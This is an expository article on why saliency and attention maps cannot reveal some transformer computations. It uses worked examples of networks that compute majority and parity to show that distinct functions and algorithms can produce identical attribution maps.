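# Computations that saliency and attention maps cannot reveal

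## What saliency and attention maps show

Saliency maps and attention maps are two common tools for explaining why a neural network gave a particular answer. Both assign a number to every position in the input sequence, where each position holds one token, such as a word piece, a bit or a bracket. In a saliency map, the numbers are scores that an analyst calculates to show how much each position mattered to an output. An attention map is a table of weights that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, produces as it runs. Either kind of map can be shown as shading over a text or an image. Developers use them to debug models, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

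Highlighting works well when the answer depends on a few parts of the input, such as the subject of a sentence or a spot on a scan. Other answers depend on the whole input, such as whether most members of a committee voted yes, or whether the number of yes votes is odd. No single position contains the answer in these cases, but saliency and attention methods still return one number per position. The inferences those numbers support depend on how transformers work and how each kind of map is computed.

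### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the equations of a layer, which can be summarized in three steps.

The layer begins by computing attention weights. It multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices to get a query q and a key k. The score of position j for position i is the product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

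aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

These weights form row i of the attention map. Next, the layer uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values v, which come from another learned matrix. It adds this average, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, to the vector already at position i. Finally, a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately, so positions exchange information only in the attention step. The network multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the vector it started with.

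In a small example, one entry of the vectors at three positions is 4, 8 and 0, and the value matrix copies that entry. The third position's attention scores for the three positions are ln 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the weighted average is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Adding the third position's own 0 leaves 4. A feed-forward network then adds ReLU(4 − 3) = 1, which brings the entry to 5.

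Setting the query and key matrices to zero makes every score 0 and every weight ⅓. The average of 4, 8 and 0 is again 4, so the layer again outputs 5. The two attention maps differ but the output is the same, although with other numbers the outputs would usually differ. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists the zero setting among its basic constructions. It is the standard way to get uniform attention, in which every position gets the same weight and the head computes a plain average. An attention map shows only the weights, not the values or what the feed-forward network does with their average.

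*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes the more elaborate layers of working transformers, which run several attention heads side by side, add up their outputs and rescale the vectors (layer normalization). In models that generate text, each position gives weight only to itself and earlier positions. A classifier reads its answer from a single position, usually the last one or a special token at the front, so people tend to inspect that position's row of the attention map.

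### How each map gets its numbers

The output being explained, such as the model's score for "yes", is f(x), where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input. Most saliency methods measure a position's effect by comparing x with a baseline x′, a neutral input or distribution of inputs. A black image is a common choice for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. The formulas below follow *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), except those for attention rollout, which follow *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020).

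| Map | Score of position i | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | How fast the output changes when xᵢ moves slightly |
| Occlusion score | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ) | The change in output when one position takes its baseline value |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt | The gradient added up along a straight path from baseline to input |
| Shapley value | (1/n!) · Σ over orders of [f(just after restoring i) − f(just before)] | The average effect of restoring position i from the baseline, over all orders of restoring |
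| Raw attention | aᵣᵢ in one head | The weight that the reading position r gives to position i |
| Attention rollout | Entry (r, i) of A_L ⋯ A₂A₁, where A = ½W + ½I in each layer | Attention weights multiplied through all L layers |

In the last row, W is a layer's attention map, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I stands for the vector that each position carries forward unchanged.

On a linear model, the methods that work from inputs and outputs recover the contribution of each term. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, the input (1, 1, 2) and a baseline of zeros. The output is 3, and the three terms contribute 3, −2 and 2. Occluding x₁ lowers the output to 0, occluding x₂ raises it to 5, and occluding x₃ lowers it to 1, so the occlusion scores are 3, −2 and 2. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because the gradient is (3, −2, 1) all along its path, and it multiplies this gradient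 by the input. Shapley values are also the same, because restoring an input changes the output by the same amount in every order.

The gradient alone gives a linear model's coefficients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input rather than how much each input contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the stake and the other 10 times. The gradient is larger for the second, so the next dollar would earn more there. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

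The scores in the linear example sum to 3, which is the output minus the baseline output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have this property, called completeness, on every model, while occlusion scores and gradients generally do not. Ancona and colleagues considered a stricter property, that the scores for any group of positions sum to the change in output when the whole group is set back to the baseline. They proved that occlusion, Integrated Gradients and three related methods satisfy it only where the model behaves linearly, and that all five then give the same map. One number per position cannot fully describe how positions act in combination.

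The methods can disagree on nonlinear models. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The result also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that, for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). Neither map is wrong, because they attribute the same output relative to different baselines.

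Abnar and Zuidema developed attention rollout after finding that raw attention was close to uniform above the third layer of a six-layer transformer, which they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. On 2,000 sentences, they compared both kinds of map with occlusion scores, computed by replacing words with an "unknown word" token. The average rank correlation with those scores was 0.29 for final-layer raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. This is decent evidence for rollout on a task where one word, the subject, largely determines the answer. But rollout still uses only attention weights, so it gives no information about values or feed-forward networks.

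### When a map reveals a computation

Many answers that depend on a whole input come from order-invariant functions, such as counts and majority votes, whose value stays the same when the input tokens are rearranged. These functions can differ greatly in sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a given input where changing one bit changes the answer. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for two unrelated axioms.) Three questions about the string 11100 illustrate this, with 1 standing for "yes", 0 for "no" and a baseline of all zeros.

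| Question | Answer | Sensitivity | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the ones outnumber the zeros? | yes | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 |
| Is the number of ones odd? | yes | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 |
| Is there at least one 1? | yes | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0 |

For any order-invariant function of bits, the number of ones, the answer and the baseline answer determine the scores in the Shapley column. A zero already has its baseline value, so restoring it changes nothing and it scores 0. The ones are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by completeness these add up to the answer minus the baseline answer. Integrated Gradients gives the same even split if the network also treats the positions alike at the fractional inputs along the path from the baseline to the input.

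A map reveals a computation only if a different computation would have produced a different map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses in a dead fish, applies a similar test to interpretability research in general: which alternative computational hypotheses does a finding rule out? What a map reveals therefore depends on the alternatives considered. The Shapley map of 11100 excludes a model that copies the first vote, since that model's map would be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The occlusion map excludes a test for "at least one". Neither map can distinguish a majority vote from a test for whether the number of 1s is odd.

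The alternatives may concern the function or the algorithm. A function specifies the answer for every input, and an algorithm is a way of getting those answers. For example, a program can determine whether ones outnumber zeros in an odd-length string of bits by keeping a running tally, or by sorting the bits and inspecting the middle one. Both algorithms compute the same function. An overseer may care about the function because it covers what a model will do on every input, including untried ones, or about the algorithm because an engineer would need it to find and repair a faulty step.

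Maps can fail the test in three ways, and the cure for one need not help with another.

**The map does not vary with the input.** An attention head with zero query and key matrices gives each of five positions a weight of ⅕, whichever bits they hold. Rollout through a single such layer gives the reading position 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, again for every string. Because the map is the same for every string, it cannot explain why one string got "yes" and another "no". A constant map can still be useful. The gradient of a linear model is also the same on every input, but it would change if the coefficients did.

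**Different functions can have the same map**, as the Shapley column above shows. This failure applies to a particular input or a limited set of inputs. On 11000, the majority answer becomes "no" while "at least one" stays "yes", and the Shapley maps differ. But they differ because their totals must match the answers, which an observer could have read without a map.

**Different algorithms for the same function get the same map.** Gradients, occlusion scores, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all depend only on the function, so the tally and the sort get identical maps on every string, and testing more inputs cannot tell them apart. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a requirement, which they call implementation invariance. Training can settle on different internal weights for the same function, and they think credit should not depend on which. That is reasonable if the purpose is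 to assign credit for an output, but it also means the map cannot show which algorithm the model used to produce it.

Some methods lack this invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) names DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample that disproves the general claim of invariance, although Sarpong and Commey list both methods as invariant under their standard rules. Attention maps can also differ between two models that give the same answers. When a map changes with the implementation, the reason may be unrelated to the algorithm, which is part of the long dispute over whether attention counts as explanation.

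This problem is different from ordinary inaccuracy, where a correct map exists but the method fails to produce it. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a test in which the correct map is known. The test hides a sentence containing a password in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, for the password. Only the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question should score. Existing methods put more than half of their total score on irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts, and more than 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. The paper's new method was 10 to 30% more accurate. Greater accuracy can't help with 11100, because the Shapley values in the table are already exact and are still the same for all three questions.

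## Majority votes: every position contributes equally

A majority vote is one of the simplest questions that depend on the whole input. The answer is yes when the average of the bits exceeds one half. Attention computes averages, so a transformer needs only one layer and one attention head to answer the question.

### A transformer that computes majority

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, describe such a network. Its attention is uniform, so each of the n positions has a weight of 1/n, and the head outputs k/n, where k is the number of ones. The positional encoding, the vector that the network adds to each token to mark its place, supplies two constants to subtract:

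score = k/n − ½ − c

The network outputs this score for "yes" and its negative for "no", and the larger output determines the answer. The small correction c makes a tied vote count as "no". The paper sets c to 1/(2n), which works for even n. But for odd n, a one-vote majority exceeds one half by exactly 1/(2n), so the score is 0 and the two outputs are equal. A correction of 1/(4n) works at every length. With that value, the string 11100 scores 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05 and gets "yes", while 11000 scores −0.15 and gets "no".

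Because the head is uniform, its attention map is the same for every string of a given length. Changing the threshold from ½ to ⅔ makes the network test for a two-thirds majority, and swapping the two outputs reverses every answer, but neither change alters the map.

A network can also compute majority without uniform attention. Suppose a head gives each 1 three times the weight of each 0. The weighted average is then 3k/(3k + n − k), which exceeds ¾ exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s. On 11100 the weights are 3/11 for each 1 and 1/11 for each 0, and the average is 9/11, or about 0.82. On 11000 the average is about 0.67. The higher threshold cancels the extra weight, so at every odd length this network gives the same answers as the uniform one, even though its attention map highlights the 1s and could suggest that the network favors them.

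### How far one vote can move the output

In the uniform network, flipping one bit changes the average by 1/n. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves a similar limit for a broad class of transformers. Changing any one input symbol except the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most C/n, where C depends on the network's weights and number of layers but not on the length of the input.

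The proof assumes that the network's vectors have a bounded size, so every attention score lies between some −A and A. A position gets the most weight when its own score is A and all the others are −A, and even then its weight is at most e²ᴬ/(n − 1). With A = 1 and 1,001 positions, that is about 0.007. In the first layer, the changed symbol can therefore make a large difference at its own position but only a difference of order 1/n anywhere else. The feed-forward network is Lipschitz continuous, which means it can magnify these differences by at most a constant factor. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, and because the number of layers is fixed, the difference at the other positions remains of order 1/n.

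The lemma limits how much the vector can change, but a small change can still reverse the answer. In a vote of 501 yes to 500 no, the majority network's score is about 0.00025, and a softmax over its two outputs gives "yes" a probability of 50.01%. If one yes becomes a no, the probability falls to 49.96% and the answer changes. Chiang and Cholak (2022) make the same distinction between accuracy and confidence in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. They built transformers that classify strings of any length correctly, but the probability assigned to the correct answer falls towards 50% as the strings get longer.

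Layer normalization can overcome the limit by enlarging very small numbers. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak add a final layer that sets every entry to zero except the score s and its negative, −s. In a vector of length d, normalization then turns s into √(d/2) if s is positive and −√(d/2) if s is negative. With d = 8, a score of 0.00025 becomes 2 and a score of −0.00075 becomes −2.

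This exception is mostly theoretical, since standard software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Chiang and Cholak point out that the lemma then applies again. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in their training runs, the score of 0.00025 rises only to about 0.08. In their tests on two other tasks, setting ε to zero made confidence independent of length. A positive ε improved confidence, but confidence still fell as strings got longer.

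### Maps of the answer and maps of the score

The difference between a smooth score and a yes-or-no answer greatly affects saliency maps. In a string of 1,001 bits, a single flip can change the majority only if the vote is 501 to 500, which happens in about 5% of strings generated by fair coin flips. Flipping any of the 501 bits on the winning side then reverses the result, so the sensitivity is 501, or about half of all positions. The other 95% of strings have a sensitivity of zero.

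The average sensitivity over all strings of this length is about 25. For majority votes in general, it grows in proportion to √n (Hahn and Rofin, 2024, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*). Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity cannot grow much faster than this, so majority is close to the limit, and a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. The average of the bits has an average sensitivity of only 1/n on Hahn and Rofin's measure, which squares each change in output. Comparing this average with a threshold causes the entire increase to √n.

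The table shows how this affects maps of the majority network, with all zeros as the baseline.

| Ones among 1,001 bits | Answer | Flips that change the answer | Occlusion scores for the answer | Shapley values for the answer | Either map for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | no | 501 | all 0 | all 0 | 1/1,001 at each 1 |
| 501 | yes | 501 | 1 at each 1 | 1/501 at each 1 | 1/1,001 at each 1 |
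| 520 | yes | 0 | all 0 | 1/520 at each 1 | 1/1,001 at each 1 |

With 520 ones, the occlusion map of the answer is blank because changing any single vote would not change the result, even though the votes together determined it. The map is also blank with 500 ones. Changing any of the 501 zeros to a one would reverse the result, but occlusion leaves the zeros unchanged because they already hold the baseline value. The map is not blank only when there are exactly 501 ones, which happens in about 2.5% of random strings.

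The map of the score has neither problem. It gives every yes vote 1/1,001 on every string, whether the method is occlusion, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. An analyst therefore needs to know which output a map explains. Layer normalization inside the network can make the score behave like the answer. When ε is zero, the normalized score takes only two values, so its maps are scaled-up copies of the answer's maps.

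Networks trained to compute majority face the same tension near a tie as hand-built ones. Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts that if the weights stay bounded, layer normalization must magnify differences by a factor of order n^(1/4) on nearly balanced strings of length n or their neighbors. Such strings are rare, though, and majority is easy to learn. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on it at lengths from 4 to 30. The solutions were far less sensitive to small weight changes than those for parity, and their sensitivity increased only slightly with string length.

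### Why averages lose the total

Majority suits attention because it depends on the proportion of yes votes, which is an average. That average discards how many members voted yes. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the strings 10 and 1100. Half the bits in each string are ones, so uniform attention returns ½ for both.

Unequal attention does not recover the count. If each 1 gets three times the weight of each 0, the weighted average is 3/(3 + 1) = ¾ for 10 and 6/(6 + 2) = ¾ for 1100, because doubling the numbers of ones and zeros doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Barbero and colleagues proved that no choice of weights can make a transformer count if it has no positional encodings and all its positions attend to one another. In every layer, all the ones share one vector and all the zeros share another, and these vectors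 depend only on the ratio of ones to zeros.

An attention map can hide this failure. The map for 10 has two entries and the map for 1100 has four, so a person looking at the second map can easily count two ones. But the network's final vector is the same for both strings, so the number of ones can't be recovered from it.

A network can recover the total if it also has information about length. One method places a special token at the start. Uniform attention then gives that token a weight of 1/n, where n now includes the token, and Chiang and Cholak store this weight alongside k/n. The two numbers determine k, and a feed-forward network can test for at least three ones by checking whether k/n − 2.5/n is positive. Positional encodings and causal masking, which stops positions from attending to later ones, can also distinguish 10 from 1100. Barbero and colleagues warn that both make the network's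 vectors depend on token order, so the network has to learn from data that order doesn't affect a count.

Limited numerical precision is another obstacle, even for majority. Many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. In that format, 501/1,001 and 500/1,001 both round to 0.5. A network that stored its average this way would lose the difference between a one-vote win and a one-vote loss before applying the threshold.

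### Additive scores and the missing threshold

Many saliency methods are easiest to interpret when a model is additive, meaning that each token contributes a fixed amount and the output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer without positional encodings cannot represent such a model across inputs of different lengths, apart from trivial cases. The proof uses inputs that repeat a single token. In an additive model, each extra copy of "perfect" in a review would raise the score by the same amount. In the transformer, attention averages the copies' identical value vectors, so the output is the same for any number of copies. The paper extends the result to several layers.

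They also trained standard transformers with positional encodings, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial reviews whose true scores were additive. When the test input repeated the word "perfect" more and more times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple feed-forward networks learned the linear increase in the true score. Shapley values for the transformers overstated the word's true weight in short inputs and understated it in long ones.

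The proof relies on changing the length, so saliency maps can still be useful for votes. When the length is fixed at n, the average is additive, and each 1 contributes 1/n. The method of removing a token therefore matters. In 11100, each 1 replaced with a 0 lowers the average by 0.2. Deleting a token instead changes the weight of all the others. Deleting one 0 raises the average from 0.6 to 0.75, and deleting the other raises it to 1. The second deletion has a larger effect than the first, so no fixed score per token can predict both.

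At a fixed length, a map of the score correctly shows who voted yes. With a baseline of ½ at every position, it also gives the no votes negative scores. This can help in an audit. If one member's yes scored zero, the network would not be using that member's vote, and unequal scores would show that some votes count more than others.

But the map omits the threshold. With 520 yes votes out of 1,001, a simple majority passes and a two-thirds majority fails, yet the maps of the two scores are identical because the constant, ½ or ⅔, cancels when a saliency method subtracts the baseline output. Printing the baseline output beside the map would distinguish the two rules here. The baseline is about −0.50 for the simple majority and −0.67 for the two-thirds rule, so adding the map's total of 0.52 gives a positive score for the first and a negative score for the second.

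Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, which gives each type of token two numbers instead of one. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines its weight when other tokens are present. The predicted score is a softmax-weighted average:

F = Σᵢ vᵢ · exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For a simple majority, ignoring the tie correction, a yes has a value of ½ and a no has a value of −½, with equal importance. For a two-thirds majority, the values are ⅓ and −⅔, so SLALOM distinguishes the two rules. In principle, three inputs are enough to do so. The strings 1 and 0 give the two values, and 10 gives the relative importance.

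Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from reviews and predicted how the output of models that classify them would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next-best method's. This is good evidence that two numbers per token describe an attention-based model better than one when the input length varies. However, SLALOM assigns a token the same two numbers wherever it appears, so it could not represent a committee whose chair has two votes. An ordinary map of the score would show the chair's yes with twice the weight of anyone else's.

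## Parity: a correct transformer with fixed attention

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It depends on the exact count, so changing any bit of any string reverses the answer, whereas a majority vote depends on a proportion and most single votes do not affect it. Parity's sensitivity therefore always equals the length of the string, the highest possible value. Chiang and Cholak nevertheless wrote out the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. It made no errors when they ran it on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits. Its attention maps are the same for every string of a given length.

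### The network on 10110

The network puts a start token at position 0, before the bits. The number of positions, n, includes this token, so n is 6 for the string 10110. The vector at each position i records the token, the fraction i/n, and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

Layer one attends uniformly to all n positions, so every position receives the same two averages. Averaging an indicator for the 1s gives k/n = 3/6, where k is the number of 1s, and averaging a marker on the start token gives 1/n = 1/6.

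The feed-forward network then compares the count with the position's own index:

mark at position i = [ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)] / n

At position 3 this is (0 − 0 + 1)/6 = 1/6. At position 1 it is (1 − 4 + 3)/6 = 0, and it is 0 everywhere else too. The mark is therefore nonzero only at the position whose index equals the count. Chiang and Cholak adapted this idea from a 1986 network by Rumelhart and colleagues, which had a separate hidden unit for each possible count and so needed more units for longer strings. In the transformer, the positions replace those units, and the same weights work for strings of any length.

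Layer two computes whether the marked position is odd. It has two heads, both read at the start token. The "odd head" gives more weight to odd positions and adds the mark. The "even head" gives more weight to even positions and subtracts the mark. A constant c sets how much more weight each head gives to its positions. The table uses c = 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
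| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention, layer one | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, odd head | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 |
| Attention, even head | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.040 |

The final score is 0.167 × (0.294 − 0.040), or about 0.042, which is positive, so the answer is "odd". Changing the last 1 to a 0 makes the count 2 and moves the mark to position 2. This swaps the two heads' weights, and the score becomes −0.042. For strings with an odd number of bits, the size of the score is always 2·tanh(c)/n². With an even number of bits, the two heads cover unequal numbers of positions. The score for a four-bit string is 0.075 if the count is odd and −0.050 if it is even, so the sign is still correct.

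The score is small and shrinks with the square of the length. At a score of 0.042, the network gives "odd" a probability of 51.1%, and for 1,001 bits the probability is about 50.00004%. Hahn's lemma predicts this low confidence, and layer normalization can remove it as described for majority.

### What the attention maps contain

The results below are derived from the published weights, not from an experiment by Chiang and Cholak. In layer one, the query and key matrices are zero, so every attention weight is 1/n. In layer two, the query depends only on whether a position holds the start token, and the key depends only on whether the position's index is odd. Both layers' attention maps would therefore be identical for 10110, 00000 and 11111, so they carry no information about the bits or the answer.

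Combining the maps does not help. The odd and even heads in the table average 0.167 at every position, so attention rollout loses even the alternating pattern. For any five-bit string, it gives the start token 0.375 and each bit 0.125.

The same attention can also serve other questions. After layer two, the vector at the start token still contains k/n, 1/n and a constant 1. The published output layer ignores these and reads only the parity score. An engineer could replace its weights so that it computes

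k/n − ½ + 1/(2n)

This is positive exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s, so the network now computes majority. Reading k/n alone tests whether the input has at least one 1, and reading k/n − 1.5/n tests whether it has at least two. All four networks have the same attention in both layers on every input and differ in one row of output weights.

A common refinement multiplies each attention weight by the size of its value vector, because a head can give a large weight to a vector of zeros. Here the refined map does depend on the bits. In layer one, it highlights the start token and every 1 equally. In layer two, it highlights only position k, the marked position, because every other value vector is zero.

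For 10110 that is position 3, which holds a 1. The string 11010 also contains three 1s, so the map again highlights position 3, which now holds a 0. Position 3 holds a 0 in four of the ten five-bit strings with three 1s. The highlighted bit has no special role in the answer, since flipping any other bit would also reverse it. Someone who already knows the algorithm can read the number of 1s from the index of the highlighted position, but someone who reads the refined map in the usual way could easily conclude that the third bit decided the answer.

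### Saliency maps of parity

Saliency maps do not use the attention weights, so they could in principle do better than attention maps. With an all-zeros baseline, though, every 1 in the input gets the same Shapley value, as it would for any order-invariant function. That value is 1/k when k, the number of 1s, is odd and 0 when k is even.

Integrated Gradients needs a function that is also defined for fractional inputs. One choice is the multilinear extension, which treats each input pᵢ as the probability that bit i is 1 and returns the probability of a "yes". For parity this is

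F(p) = ½ − ½(1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)⋯(1 − 2pₙ)

Along the path from all zeros to the input, the k inputs that end at 1 all equal t, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for each of them is (1 − 2t)ᵏ⁻¹. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/k for odd k. For even k, the positive first half of the path cancels the negative second half, so the integral is 0. Integrated Gradients on this extension therefore gives the same map as Shapley values.

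Writing parity as a sum of products also shows the cancellation. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) uses this form for general Boolean functions. When every bit other than a and b is 0, parity is a + b − 2ab. If a and b are both 1, each contributes 1 on its own and loses 1 as its half of the product term, for a total of 0. The map is blank because these two large effects cancel, even though flipping either bit would reverse the answer.

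Parity's Shapley map is zero everywhere on strings with an even number of 1s, which are half of all strings. On those strings it is identical to the map of a model that always outputs "even". The occlusion map is more informative, because setting a 1 to 0 always reverses parity. It gives every 1 a score of +1 if the number of 1s is odd and −1 if it is even.

For majority, explaining the underlying score instead of the yes-or-no answer fixed the blank maps. This does not work for parity, because the score changes direction with every additional 1. In Chiang and Cholak's network on five-bit strings, the score moves in straight lines between −0.042 when the number of 1s is even and 0.042 when it is odd. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.028 to each 1 in 10110, a third of the rise from −0.042 to 0.042, and 0 to every bit of a string with an even number of 1s. The plain gradient does not exist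 at any actual bit string, because the score's slope changes abruptly at every whole number of 1s.

The Shapley values change if each missing bit is treated as a fair coin flip instead of a 0. As long as at least one bit is missing, the chance of an odd count is exactly ½, so restoring a bit changes this chance only if it is the last one restored. The chance then moves from ½ to 1 if the answer is "odd", or to 0 if it is "even". Each position is last in 1/n of the orders, where n now counts only the bits, so every position has a Shapley value of ½/n if the answer is "odd" and −½/n if it is "even". In 10110, every position scores 0.1, including the zeros.

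This map correctly shows that every bit matters equally, unlike the map with a baseline of zeros. But it is the same for 10110, 00001 and 11111, and its sign only repeats the answer. It would also be hard to estimate on long strings, because analysts usually sample the orders in which bits are restored, and at 1,001 bits a given position affects the value in only one of every 1,001 orders.

### Five functions with one map

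For the string 10110, the answer to all five questions in the table is "yes", and all five have the same Shapley map when the baseline is all zeros, so the map cannot distinguish them. Four of the questions are order-invariant, so their maps must agree. The fifth depends on three fixed positions. Its answer becomes "yes" only when the last of the three is restored, and each is last equally often, so they get equal credit.

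| Question about 10110 | Shapley values, baseline of zeros | Occlusion scores, baseline of zeros | Bits whose flip changes the answer | Shapley values, fair-coin baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | ⅓ at each 1 | 1 at each 1 | all five | 0.10 at every bit |
| Do the 1s outnumber the 0s? | ⅓ at each 1 | 1 at each 1 | the three 1s | 0.27 at each 1, −0.15 at each 0 |
| Are positions 1, 3 and 4 all 1? | ⅓ at each 1 | 1 at each 1 | the three 1s | 0.29 at each 1, 0 at each 0 |
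| Are there at least two 1s? | ⅓ at each 1 | 0 everywhere | none | 0.10 at each 1, −0.06 at each 0 |
| Is there at least one 1? | ⅓ at each 1 | 0 everywhere | none | 0.02 at each 1, −0.01 at each 0 |

Occlusion separates the first three questions from the last two. Flipping each bit in turn, including the zeros, also separates parity from majority and the three-position rule, because only parity changes when a 0 is flipped. Single flips on this string cannot separate majority from the three-position rule, or "at least two" from "at least one", but changing two bits together can. Blanking two of the 1s leaves a single 1, which satisfies "at least one" but not "at least two". Moving a 1 from position 3 to position 2 preserves the majority but breaks the three-position rule.

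These five are a small sample of the functions that share the map. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values for 10110 depend only on the model's outputs for the eight strings with zeros in positions 2 and 5. Its outputs for the other 24 five-bit strings can be anything. About 168 million of the 4.3 billion possible yes-or-no functions of five bits give exactly this map.

The fair-coin baseline separates all five questions, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. But computing that map exactly requires the model's answers to all 32 strings, and anyone who has those answers already knows the function. A few well-chosen tests are much cheaper. The answers to 11010, 10010 and 10000 are enough to tell the five apart:

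| Question | 11010 | 10010 | 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | yes | no | yes |
| More 1s than 0s | yes | no | no |
| Positions 1, 3 and 4 all 1 | no | no | no |
| At least two 1s | yes | yes | no |
| At least one 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The tests work because the analyst had a short list of candidates. Without one, three answers would leave 2²⁹ functions of five bits standing.

### How many layers parity needs

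Fixed attention is a feature of Chiang and Cholak's design, and other transformers compute parity with attention that depends on the bits. Chiang and Cholak's network also relies on a positional encoding, i/n, that changes with the length n of the string. Models that generate text cannot easily use this encoding, because most positions have no access to the final length.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this requirement by adding a third layer. One of their layers gives each 1 a raw weight of 1 and each 0 a raw weight of 0.01 divided by the input length. On 10110, each 1 then gets about a third of the attention and each 0 gets less than 0.1%. The average is slightly below 1, and the shortfall determines the count. The last layer puts nearly all its attention on the position whose index equals the count and reads off whether that index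 is odd. On 11010, which also has three 1s, its attention map therefore highlights the third token, a 0, even without correcting for the size of the values.

That construction still needed every position to attend to every other, and it set no limit on how large the positional encoding could grow. In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues fixed both problems with a four-layer design that works with causal masking and has a positional encoding that grows no faster than a polynomial in the position. It also uses ordinary softmax attention and needs no layer normalization. These conditions are close to those in real language models. The design splits the string into interleaved pieces so that the count in each is small compared with the length, finds the parity of every piece in parallel, much as the three-layer network does, and then combines the results.

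As noted for majority, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer is not enough. Hsu (2026) points out in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that their proof assumes the feed-forward network after the attention step has a fixed size. If the network can grow with the string, one attention head is enough, because the head can supply the average and a large enough network can trace the zigzag. Hsu also estimated the size required. For a feed-forward network of fixed depth ℓ and width m, with h heads and a margin between the two answers that does not shrink too fast, h·mˡ (m raised to the depth) must grow almost in proportion to the length. Real models have thousands of hidden units in every layer, so this result does not exclude parity in one layer for strings of moderate length.

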